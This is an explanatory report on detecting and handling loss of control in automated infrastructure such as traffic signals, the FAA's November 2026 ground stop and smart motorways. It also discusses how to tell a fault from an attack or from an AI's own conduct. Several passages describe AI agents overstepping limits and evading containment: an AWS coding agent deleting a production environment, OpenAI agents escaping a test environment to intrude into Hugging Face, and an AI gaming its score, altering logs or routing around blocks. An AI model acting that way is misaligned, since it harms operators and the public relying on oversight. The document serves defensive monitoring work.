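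These sources are independent only if they keep working when the system they monitor fails. A camera that uses the same cable as the traffic signals will lose its connection along with them if that cable fails. MITRE recommends a separate communications channel based on different technology, such as a mobile network.

### Readback

Readback means checking a command by measuring its effect instead of trusting the system's acknowledgement. In the signal region, an engineer might pick a quiet junction, exclude it from the AI's control and lengthen one green light from 30 seconds to 37. The engineer then times the light on a camera that doesn't use the signal network. If the lights run on a 90-second cycle, the longer green should appear within two cycles, or three minutes. The engineer checks again a few minutes later, after the AI has issued its next timings, to see whether the change has lasted.

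The engineer asks for an odd number of seconds because if the AI might have chosen the same green time anyway, seeing it on the camera would prove very little.

FirstEnergy's IT staff had no such check. When they restarted the server at 15:08, its diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, so they concluded that the repair had worked. The alarm software was running but still frozen. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming through again. A test alarm would have exposed the problem an hour before the collapse.

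A control centre can also make readbacks routinely. If it automatically tested one junction a minute, it would detect a fault that blocks all its commands within about four minutes, because the next test would start within a minute and its result would take three minutes to see. That is most of the six minutes available at the motorway exit ramp. A fault in a single cabinet could go unnoticed much longer, because a full round of 2,000 junctions takes more than 33 hours. The agency might therefore test dangerous junctions more often than quiet ones.

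Cameras can't check the shared inference service, so its operators have to send it test requests with known answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, a single test will probably miss the problem, but thirty tests have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one wrong answer. At one test a minute, that takes half an hour, during which the service gives about 2,000 wrong answers to real requests. Ten tests a minute would shorten the delay to three minutes and reduce the wrong answers to about 200, while adding only 1.5 percent to the load. The tests must cover different kinds of request, or they will miss faults that affect only some kinds.

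Operators can check a stop order in the same way. After cutting off one client agency, they send a request through that client's connection and confirm that no answer comes back.

### How many missed heartbeats should raise an alarm

Each of the 2,000 local controllers sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day. If 1 percent of all heartbeats go missing, the control centre will record 172,800 misses a day. It can't raise an alarm for each one, so it has to wait until the same controller misses several in a row.

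Suppose first that the losses are random, so that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. The chance that three particular heartbeats in a row go missing is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But the region sends 17.28 million heartbeats a day, and a run of misses could begin at any of them. The expected number of false alarms a day is:

0.01³ × 8,640 × 2,000 ≈ 17

If the alarm waits for five misses, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.0017 a day, or about one every 19 months. The delay increases from 30 seconds to 50, which looks like an excellent trade-off.

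This trade-off assumes that heartbeats are lost at random, but on a real network they often aren't. A radio link may fade during heavy rain, or a piece of network equipment may restart and drop all traffic for a minute. If each junction loses one percent of the day, or 864 seconds, in one-minute gaps, it has about 14 gaps a day. Each gap contains six missed heartbeats, which is enough to set off the alarm whether the threshold is three misses or five.

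| Misses in a row before an alarm | Delay | False alarms if losses are random | False alarms if the same losses come in one-minute gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 17 a day | 28,800 a day |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 1 in 19 months | 28,800 a day |
| 7 | 70 seconds | 1 in about 16,000 years | None |

Both right-hand columns have the same proportion of missing heartbeats. The threshold should depend on how long the gaps last, so the agency should measure them for a few weeks and set the threshold just above their usual length.

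### When many junctions go silent together

Losses at different junctions can also have a single cause. If 50 junctions share one link to the control centre and it fails, 50 alarms will arrive within seconds of each other. Staff who treat them as separate faults may send out 50 crews when one call to the telecommunications company would be enough.

The control centre can use this pattern to detect large failures sooner. If 1 percent of heartbeats are lost independently, about 20 of the 2,000 junctions miss a heartbeat in any 10-second period. A count of 50 or more would occur by chance less than once in 20 years. The control centre can therefore raise an alarm as soon as 50 junctions miss a heartbeat in the same 10 seconds.

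The rule is therefore to wait for several missed heartbeats in a row when one junction goes silent, but to act at once when many do. Staff should then find the silent junctions on a map of the network. If they all use one link, that link has probably failed. If they are scattered across the region, the central system is more likely to be at fault. If all 2,000 junctions fall silent together, the computer that receives the heartbeats may have stopped.

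Servers and control centres also exchange heartbeats, and a false alarm can do damage. If a backup server stops receiving heartbeats while the main server is still running, it may take over, so that both issue commands at once. Engineers call this split-brain. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a presentation by the US grid operator PJM on a communications failure between two control centres, recommends extra redundancy to prevent it. It also recommends robust heartbeat protocols and placing servers where operations staff work.

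### Silence from the alarm system

When an alarm system is quiet, nothing may be wrong, or the system may have failed. FirstEnergy's operators assumed that nothing was wrong. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force points out that engineers can set up an alarm system to warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such feature.

The simplest remedy is a test alarm every five minutes. A program inserts a fake fault into the incoming data, and a separate device in the control room sounds a buzzer if the corresponding alarm doesn't appear. The test has to follow the whole path that a real alarm would take. A test that only checked whether the alarm software was running would have passed for most of the 88 minutes before FirstEnergy's operators recognised the failure, and failed only while the servers themselves were down.

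Unusual quiet is also a warning. If a control room normally receives 30 alarms an hour at random times, the chance of a given 15 minutes passing without one is about 1 in 1,800. Real alarms tend to come in clusters and are rarer at night, so this figure is too simple to use as a threshold, but it suggests that someone should check the alarm system after 15 minutes of silence during rush hour.

### Looking for AI loss of control from outside

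None of these signs depends on the cause of the failure. For AI loss of control in particular, Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs. They also found that detection relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with little independent checking.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose that outsiders should look as well, using open-source intelligence, which is the systematic analysis of publicly available information. They describe 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI might leave and give priority to three methods of finding them:

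- collecting conversations in which users report that an AI deceived or defied them
- looking for unexpected connections between an AI system and outside computers, including signs that it has copied itself
- comparing what an AI tells its operators with what it actually does

They want an international monitoring body, independent of the AI companies, to do this work.

The proposal is based on a literature review and 14 interviews with specialists. The researchers did not validate their methods on a real case of AI loss of control, because they knew of no confirmed one when they published in June 2026. The first method has the most supporting evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold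 over that period. Some of the increase could reflect wider use of AI or a greater willingness to post strange conversations, so the increase alone doesn't show that models became less controllable.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the most useful evidence is in private records, such as a model's internal logs. An agency watching its own system can obtain those logs if its contracts allow it, but it needs an answer within minutes. Public conversations about a supplier's model might give the agency a reason to be careful weeks in advance, but a duty engineer can't use them to check whether a junction has changed to flashing red.

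Some of the traces are more useful to an agency than to outside observers. The researchers rate unexpected connections as hard to detect from public information, but an agency can record all the traffic on its own network. The signal AI needs to contact only the local controllers, its sensors and the control centre, so any other connection should raise an alarm.

The interviewees also consistently endorsed over-thoroughness, where an AI does far more than its task requires, as a warning sign. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The equivalent in the signal region would be an AI that changes 40 junctions when staff have asked it to retime one. An agency could also set an alarm that goes off when a single request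 exceeds a limit on the number of junctions it may affect.

The interviews and literature also suggested that people check AI agents' work less carefully as the agents prove useful. An agency can measure this in its own staff. At the inference service, call-takers might change 5 percent of the AI's rankings in its first months and almost none a year later. Either the AI has improved or the call-takers have stopped checking, and the drill with fictional emergency calls would show which has happened.

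## Telling a fault from an attack or from the AI's own conduct

Blank screens, missed heartbeats and failed readbacks look much the same whether a cable has broken, an intruder has taken over or the AI is acting against its instructions. Staff need to know the cause because the remedies conflict. Restarting a server often fixes a fault, but after an attack it can erase traces of the intruder without locking them out. If the AI's own conduct caused the problem, a restart puts the AI back in operation.

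Finding the cause can take days, but the public needs protection within minutes. On November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped nearly all departures in the country about 20 minutes after its network became unstable. Almost three weeks later, officials and the companies involved still gave different accounts of the cause.

### Five kinds of evidence

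The table lists the evidence each cause would probably leave. It is based on reasoning and a few known cases. The last column can't be tested because nobody has a record of infrastructure failures caused by AI.

| Evidence | Fault | Attack | The AI's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent changes | A repair, an update or an expired licence | Often none, or a change that nobody approved | A new model, a new goal or wider permissions |
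| Affected sites | Share a cable, a device type or a software version | Are valuable targets, or accept the same stolen password | Lie within the AI's reach, and the changes serve its goal |
| Logins | Normal | An unknown account, or a staff account at an odd hour | The AI's own account, doing things outside its task |
| Logs | Gaps, but no edits | Deleted or edited entries | Deleted or edited entries, or AI reports that contradict its actions |
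| Reaction to a block | The problem stops or repeats itself | A new route, perhaps after a pause | A new route, perhaps within seconds |

Recent changes are quick to check, but a busy agency has always changed something recently. If staff and contractors make five changes a day in the signal region, there will also have been about five changes in the 24 hours before an intruder's attack. A change is much stronger evidence that it caused the failure if it was made minutes earlier at the place where the failure began, and stronger still if reversing it ends the trouble.

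Staff can compare the map of failures with lists of which junctions share a cable, received an update that week, or accept the same password. If thirty failed junctions scattered across the region all have the same model of controller, that would suggest a fault. An attacker might pick the junctions around a hospital. If the AI's own conduct is the cause, the changes should make some sense given its goal. For example, an AI that aims for low average delay might keep the lights green for longer on the main roads while a few cars on each side street wait for ten minutes.

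Login records show which account sent a command, but not who was using it. An attacker who steals the AI's password will send commands under the AI's name, and one who corrupts its data can make it misbehave without logging in.

An edited log is far more suspicious than an incomplete one, because a full disk can leave a gap but doesn't remove one account's entries and keep the rest. Staff can check for deletions by comparing the system's log with a copy stored elsewhere. If the copy contains entries missing from the original, someone or something deleted them after they were recorded.

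Staff have to produce the last kind of evidence themselves. In the signal region, an engineer could block the AI's server from sending timings to one group of junctions. A faulty program will either stop or keep sending the same commands into the block. If new timings reach those junctions by another route, something may be trying to get around the block. But many networks switch to a backup line automatically, which can look like adaptation, so engineers need a list of everything their system does by itself when a link fails. An intruder may also wait, so a lack of new activity after a block doesn't prove that the cause was a fault.

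### The air-traffic failure of November 13, 2026

The FAA directs aircraft between airports from 22 regional en route centres. A contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates the telecommunications network that connects the centres to their radars and radios. At 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, November 13, radar and communications across the country became unstable, according to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy in The Watchers' *US flights resume after FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026). The problem affected 17 of the 22 centres and several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. According to WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, controllers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines.

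The FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop at about 3:54 p.m., according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). Only critical military, police and emergency flights could take off. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says the order was issued "out of an abundance of caution". About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. Controllers and pilots used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to land them safely, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

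MeriTalk reported that the FAA identified the immediate problem in an update two days later. Older equipment had become unstable while receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A deliberate attempt to overload the network could have looked much the same to a controller.

The flood seemed to come from a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris blocked both, and the network stabilised. The FAA also disabled a broadcasting function on the routers where the flood began, and on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, though the ground stop didn't cause all of them.

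Two kinds of evidence from the table pointed to a fault. L3Harris had been installing a new router at El Dorado that afternoon, and the flood ended when the company blocked the two sites, with no report of it starting again elsewhere.

### From the first afternoon to the hearings

On the first day, officials knew much less. The FAA said only that multiple centres had communication issues and that its technicians were investigating. *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Duffy's first post said all the centres were affected. An analyst who compared the affected sites with a network map that afternoon would have started from the wrong list.

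*Air travel issues to persist well into Sunday, officials say* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House called an emergency meeting in the Situation Room and that federal agencies tried to determine whether a cyberattack was under way. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that there was "no cyberattack" and that the failure appeared "mechanically driven", but added that officials were still looking and wouldn't rule one out.

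Some people suspected AI because the FAA had expanded a new AI system called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres on November 10, three days before the failure. When a reporter asked Mullin about the timing, he replied, "We're looking at that." SMART doesn't control aircraft. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* explains that a team near Washington uses it to prepare recommendations, which the FAA's command centre passes to controllers for consideration.

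The company that designed SMART denied any connection on the first day, though it would have had a strong interest in denying one. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the next day that there was no evidence of anything nefarious or AI-related (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). The physical evidence is more convincing than either statement, because the flood came from network equipment at two remote sites and the network recovered once L3Harris had blocked them. It appears to be a coincidence that the failure came three days after the expansion.

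On November 14, Duffy blamed the router installation but didn't know whether the installer had made a mistake or the router was faulty. By November 15, investigators were also interested in Amarillo, where a contractor had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. L3Harris took both sites' routers to Florida for tests with engineers from the FAA and the two router makers, and the FBI remained involved, according to FOX 4's *FAA ground stop*. The following week, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said an investigation had found no cyberattack and no coordinated operation by a foreign state (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

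Officials had therefore largely settled on a fault within two days. They then spent weeks arguing about which fault it was:

- **L3Harris, November 30:** two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable made the problem worse.
- **Bedford, December 1:** a technician had tried to install the router on October 21 and failed. He returned on November 13, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault that kept the router from configuring itself properly. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford as saying that the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off the flood on a backup copper line.
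- **Duffy, December 2:** L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a loop of data, and hadn't monitored the network adequately. "This was our vendor's error," he told senators, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*.

Cisco, which made the older routers, wrote in a postmortem that L3Harris had placed routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network when they were better suited to its centre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new Juniper routers, said its product had worked as the contractor configured it. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports both claims.

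Each company mostly blames somebody else. Evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' word comes from officials, who said contractors had installed the same device at least 68 times on the FAA's network without trouble. This suggests that something unusual about the El Dorado installation mattered, such as the faulty line, but it doesn't explain why the Amarillo router also malfunctioned. The companies' explanations could also each be partly true, since a bad line, a poor configuration and two awkwardly matched routers could all have contributed.

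During an incident, an operator can leave most of the argument over the cause to investigators. But the agency needs the answer before it installs the next router. The FAA suspended further installations, according to Travel Noire (2026).

Earlier failures also gave the FAA good reason to suspect a fault first. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) describes how a system that sends safety notices to pilots failed in 2023, halting departures nationwide. People feared a cyberattack, but the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files. In 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted flights, and the system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers also failed. These are only two cases, so checking for an attack in November was still sensible.

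### The dispute over the logs

At the Senate hearing on December 2, Duffy complained that L3Harris wouldn't hand over its logs from the day of the failure. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that agency officials had begun reviewing the logs at its headquarters on November 14.

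Both statements could be accurate, because reading logs in a company's office isn't the same as having a copy. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate. His memo, quoted in ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), refers to possible misrepresentations about testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and said it would cooperate.

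The dispute shows how a contract can limit an agency's ability to diagnose a failure. Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding the logs, not altering them, but an agency without its own copy would have trouble ruling out alteration in any incident. It would have to get its evidence from a company that might be responsible for the failure. An agency can avoid this problem by continuously copying the logs to its own storage.

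The agency also needs people who can interpret the logs. The Wall Street Journal reports that an FAA employee helped identify El Dorado as the apparent source several hours after the trouble began, and that Cisco blamed L3Harris's slow detection for prolonging the incident. L3Harris said it staffs its operations centre around the clock.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Four months earlier, investigators had traced a different incident to the conduct of AI systems. Giella recounts that in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' cyber skills, the agents escaped a controlled test environment and gained unauthorised access to a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

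The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. In the FAA's case, technicians found the apparent source and stabilised the network on the same day.

The agents may have been trying to do well in the test, which wouldn't have required any hostility towards Hugging Face. A signal AI that learns from sensor readings might similarly interfere with a sensor because that improves its score. Its operators would then find unauthorised changes that all made the AI's results look better, and few human intruders would have a reason to make such changes.

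The incident also complicates the table, because it was an outside attack for Hugging Face but the conduct of its own AI for OpenAI. An agency that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell whether a person or another organisation's AI is responsible until that organisation checks its records. The agency should lock the intruder out in either case, but if the intruder is an AI, only the organisation running it can shut it down.

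The agents were being tested on hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to what a model that sets green times would do. They are a closer comparison for the shared inference service if it runs a general-purpose model that can use software tools. The case also involved Hugging Face rather than a road or power network, and it doesn't show an infrastructure AI resisting its own operators.

### A worked example: someone has altered the logs

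Suppose that the signal region's commands stop working, and engineers compare the AI server's log with the agency's own copy and find that someone or something has deleted 20 minutes of entries from the server. They can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much this should change their minds about the cause. It combines how likely each cause was beforehand, called the prior, with how often each cause would produce this evidence.

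All the figures here are invented. Before looking at the logs, the engineers put the chance of a fault at 95 percent, an attack at 4.9 percent and the AI's own conduct at 0.1 percent. They estimate that altered logs would turn up in 1 in 1,000 faults, 20 percent of attacks and 30 percent of cases of AI conduct. It is easiest to picture 100,000 incidents:

| Cause | Incidents out of 100,000 | Chance of altered logs | Incidents with altered logs | Share of those incidents |
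|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95,000 | 0.001 | 95 | about 9% |
| Attack | 4,900 | 0.2 | 980 | about 89% |
| AI's own conduct | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | about 3% |

Altered logs appear in 1,105 of the 100,000 incidents, and 980 of those are attacks. The same calculation as a formula is:

P(attack | altered logs) = (0.049 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.3) ≈ 0.89

The three shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. Finding altered logs has reduced the chance of a fault from 95 percent to 9 percent, but it has done little to distinguish an attack from the AI's own conduct, since both often produce altered logs. An attack was 49 times as likely as AI conduct before the finding and is still about 33 times as likely. To distinguish the two, the engineers need different evidence, such as an outside login or a pattern of changes that raises the AI's score.

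The result also depends on what counts as "altered". If engineers count every unexplained gap, more faults will appear to have altered logs. If 1 in 100 faults did, instead of 1 in 1,000, there would be 950 such faults instead of 95, and the chance that an altered log came from a fault would be about 48 percent. Engineers should therefore check the separate copy to confirm that the missing entries once existed before they treat a gap as tampering.

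### Why nobody has a sound prior for AI conduct

The answer also changes with the prior for the AI's own conduct. In this table, the prior for an attack stays at 4.9 percent and the prior for a fault makes up the rest:

| Prior for AI conduct | Fault, after altered logs | Attack, after altered logs | AI conduct, after altered logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% | 91% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 89% | 3% |
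| 1% | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| 5% | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The AI's own conduct becomes the most likely cause once its prior probability rises above about 3.3 percent. Two sensible engineers could therefore read the same log and disagree about the cause if one started with a prior of 0.1 percent and the other with 5 percent.

Records can settle some of this disagreement for faults and attacks. A power company can use NERC's reports on failed grid control systems, for example, to estimate roughly how often software and telecommunications links break. It can't use them to estimate how often an AI's own conduct causes a failure, because the systems in those reports had no AI in charge.

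The absence of known cases only loosely limits how often an AI could be the cause of a loss of control. If investigators had examined 300 losses of control in AI-run systems and found none that the AI had caused, the true share could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In the table, a 1 percent prior leads to a 22 percent chance of AI conduct once investigators find altered logs. There appears to be no public record of 300 such investigations, and a past investigator who never considered the AI could have recorded its conduct as a software fault.

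Even a good record would soon be out of date, because a supplier can replace the model overnight with one that may have different abilities and tendencies. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that the probability isn't zero for capable agents in a hacking test, but it doesn't provide a rate for a signal network.

The agency can instead use a range of priors and check whether its next action would change within that range. If logs have been altered, the action usually wouldn't change. The chance of an ordinary fault is then below 10 percent in every row of the table, so the engineers should treat the system as untrustworthy, block commands from both outsiders and the AI, and call in security investigators.

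### What must not wait for the answer

Several steps make sense under all three causes, and staff should take them before they know which one they face:

- Put dangerous equipment into its safe state, or hand it to local controllers. The FAA stopped departures while attack, fault and even AI were still under discussion.
- Cut the AI's ability to send commands, along with any remote access that suppliers don't need for the response.
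- Halt all maintenance and updates, including contractors' work at remote sites. Duffy told senators that his department had expected work at El Dorado to have little or no effect on national airspace.
- Save the logs somewhere that neither the AI nor a supplier can change them, and write down the times of important events by hand.
- Discuss the response over telephones or radios outside the affected network, because an intruder or an AI with access to staff messages could read the plan.

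If saving the logs would delay the first two steps, saving them has to wait. An agency that already receives a continuous copy of the logs doesn't face this choice.

These precautions have drawbacks. The ground stop disrupted travel for days, and cutting off the shared inference service would take away a tool that emergency call-takers rely on. The service's duty officer could first tell call-takers to rank calls themselves instead of using the AI's rankings, which would protect callers from a bad ranking while staff decide whether to stop the whole service.

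Restarting the AI and publicly naming a culprit can both wait. Mullin's early statement that there was no cyberattack turned out to be right, but he made it while agencies were still checking. An agency could instead say which services have stopped, what people should do and when it will next report, all of which it can know on the first afternoon.

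## Keeping the public safe while the automated system is out of use

When staff can no longer trust an automated system, they put it into a safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm. Traffic signals usually flash red, which American drivers treat as a stop sign. Aircraft are safest on the ground, although the FAA's ground stop in November 2026 did not help planes already in the air. Refinery operators shut down the unit and release the pressure.

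Some services can't be made safe by shutting them down. A power company can't switch off its grid as a precaution, because hospitals would have to run on generators and traffic signals would go dark. An emergency-call service that stops answering puts callers in danger. These services need fallback operation, which means running at reduced capacity by hand, on local controllers or on an older system. Traffic signals can be set to flashing red for a while, but a busy city can't run that way for long, so they eventually need fallback operation too.

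CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises operators to plan for safe operation or shutdown on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". A plan that starts by sending a command through that system does not follow this advice.

### The conflict monitor in the signal cabinet

An American traffic-signal cabinet contains a conflict monitor, a device separate from the local controller. The monitor holds a list of the green lights that may safely be on together. In the traditional design, technicians set this list with wire links on a removable card. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and compares it with the list. If two conflicting greens have power at the same time for about half a second, the monitor trips relays that disconnect the controller from the lamps and connect a simple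 flasher instead. The signals then flash until a technician resets the monitor at the cabinet.

The monitor works whatever the central AI does, because it takes no instructions from the control centre. Two conflicting green lights can appear only if both lamp wires have power, and the monitor measures those wires directly.

The monitor prevents only accidents caused by conflicting greens. It would not have reacted to the 12-second green at the motorway exit ramp, and it does not help in a power cut. An intruder or an AI that could rewrite the controllers' software might also trip the monitors on purpose by ordering conflicting greens everywhere. Drivers would see the conflicting greens for no more than a moment, but all 2,000 junctions would be left flashing, and a crew would have to visit each one to reset it. With 40 crews and half an hour per junction, the resets would take 25 hours.

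Refineries use the same principle, with mixed results. In Becht's *Under Pressure*, Jeff Johns, an engineer with more than 35 years in the industry, describes a night shift that lost its screens and some of its controls on a unit that treats naphtha. The operators wrongly concluded that the unit was cooling down and could safely wait. Even at its lowest setting, the furnace was heating its outlet to the limit of more than 1,000°F. After about an hour, a separate safety system shut off the furnace. Johns says this prevented a ruptured tube.

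In another of his cases, the control system and the safety system failed together. Some emergency valves closed while others stayed open, and the operators had to work out the unit's condition from what they could see on site before shutting it down. An agency therefore can't assume that a safety device is independent because it is housed separately. Engineers have to check what it shares with the main system, such as a power supply, a network connection or a technician's password.

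### Running 2,000 junctions without the AI

When controllers in the signal region stop accepting the AI's commands, they first fall back on fixed timings stored in each cabinet, which they follow by time of day. Neighbouring junctions use the cabinets' clocks to coordinate their green lights, so if the outage lasts for days, crews should check that the clocks still agree.

Staff can trust the stored timings only if the AI could never change them. If it could, or if an intruder has been in the controllers' software, staff should compare the timings in a sample of cabinets with a copy kept elsewhere. Where they don't match, the junction's signals should flash red until someone reloads the correct timings.

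Flashing red isn't safe everywhere. At the exit ramp, for example, it can let the queue fill the ramp. Suppose one car enters the junction every three seconds and the four approaches take turns, so each clears five cars a minute. Nine a minute come down the ramp, so the queue grows by four a minute, and a ramp with room for 30 cars fills in seven and a half minutes. The stored plan, with its 30-second green, would have kept the ramp clear, so it is the safe state at this junction. If staff can't use it, they must send a police officer or close the ramp.

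Police are the next fallback, and an expensive one. If 200 of the 2,000 junctions are critical and each needs two officers on each of three shifts, the total is:

200 × 2 × 3 = 1,200 officer-shifts a day

That is 8,400 shifts a week. If each officer works five, the region needs 1,680 officers for traffic duty alone, without allowing for sickness. Few police forces could spare them for long. The agency could instead staff the 50 worst junctions around the clock and the other 150 for only one shift, which cuts the requirement from 1,200 officer-shifts a day to 600. But it has to choose the 50 beforehand with the police, who will have their own view of which junctions matter.

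### When San Francisco's signals went dark

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic signals at once. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Police directed traffic at junctions by hand, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. Asking people not to travel requires no police officers, so a road authority should have the announcement ready.

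The city also had driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request human confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

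The cars relied on people as their fallback, and the company had enough staff for an ordinary day. Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. But a check that makes sense for a single car can fail when hundreds of cars need it in the same hour.

Two other problems made things worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also took down mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen cars could get in the way in an earthquake or a fire. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some stalled taxis were blocking other taxis. Remote staff who handle each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

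Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer human checks. The company doesn't say how many requests it received or how long cars waited, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the shorter queue justifies the loss of checks.

### Smart motorways that staff could not control

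National Highways, the state-owned company that runs England's main roads, has much more experience of fallback operation. It manages 446 miles of smart motorway, where electronic signs set speed limits and close lanes. On some stretches the hard shoulder has become a permanent traffic lane, so a driver who breaks down may have to stop in live traffic. Radar is meant to detect the stopped car, and staff then light a red X above the lane.

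On a Wednesday in autumn 2022, drivers on the M6, M1 and A1(M) saw "mile upon mile" of lane closures that nobody had intended, and some signs displayed two different speed limits. The problem lasted from about 14:30 until almost midnight, according to BBC's *National Highways apologises over smart motorway sign failure*. National Highways imposed speed limits on some routes, sent out extra patrols and eventually reset the system. In The Independent's *National Highways apologise after ‘unexpected issues’ with smart motorways*, a campaigner against smart motorways said that her sources inside National Highways couldn't control the signs at all. Her account is second-hand, but it fits what drivers reported.

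The February 22, 2023 failure is better documented and was clearly a loss of control. For about two hours, operators couldn't set message signs or switch off red X signs that were already lit, according to Highways News' *National Highways investigates Smart Motorway outage*. The radar that detects stopped vehicles also failed on several motorways. Cameras still worked, and National Highways sent traffic officers to the most dangerous places after an emergency national meeting, according to Highways Magazine's *National Highways urgently investigates smart motorway tech crashes*. The company said it didn't believe anyone had been hurt.

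Each time, the company uses much the same fallback of slower traffic, more patrols and people watching cameras. For planned maintenance, it also places recovery trucks nearby and picks the quietest hours, according to a minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament. These measures are sensible, but each depends on something else still working. A lower speed limit, for example, helps only if staff can display it. On April 2, 2025, all the emergency roadside telephones failed across the country, as did all the cameras except those in two tunnels. The company had to rely on patrols and reduced speeds without them for part of an outage that lasted three and a half hours, according to the *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) by the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's road and rail regulator.

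Small failures are routine. Highways Magazine's *Panorama faulty smart motorway tech means Russian roulette* cites BBC figures showing that smart motorways lost power 397 times between June 2022 and February 2024. At one junction on the M6, signs, signals, cameras and radar were all out for five days. National Highways replied that smart motorways are its safest roads, according to the BBC's *Claims that smart motorways tech leaves drivers at risk*. That could be true despite the failures, since the count of power losses doesn't measure the harm they caused.

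The normal system is also imperfect. In tests in 2025, the radar detected 85 percent of stopped vehicles, and its alerts took 16 seconds on average. The Office of Rail and Road found that message signs across the network were available only about 91 percent of the time that year, against a target of 95 percent. Patrols are therefore part of normal operation, and staff get regular practice in working around broken equipment, unlike staff at an agency whose AI almost never fails.

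### The attack on Ukraine's power distributors

A power company has to restore electricity to its customers, whereas a motorway can keep running slowly. On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distributors in Ukraine, all within half an hour. They had obtained staff passwords, probably months earlier, and used the companies' control software to open the circuit breakers. They also took over the operators' workstations, locking the operators out.

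SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by a security-training institute and the North American grid's information-sharing centre, describes how the attackers then obstructed the recovery. They wiped computers and corrupted the small devices that pass commands to the substation equipment, so operators couldn't have switched the power back on remotely even with working screens. At one company they set the backup power supply to fail, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls to stop customers from reporting outages.

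The companies switched to manual operation, with crews working the breakers at the substations, and restored power within several hours. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours. But when the US government published its account nine weeks later, all three companies were still running under what it called constrained operations. The US team based that account on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence independently, but the interviews and documents supported one another, and SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack as confirmed.

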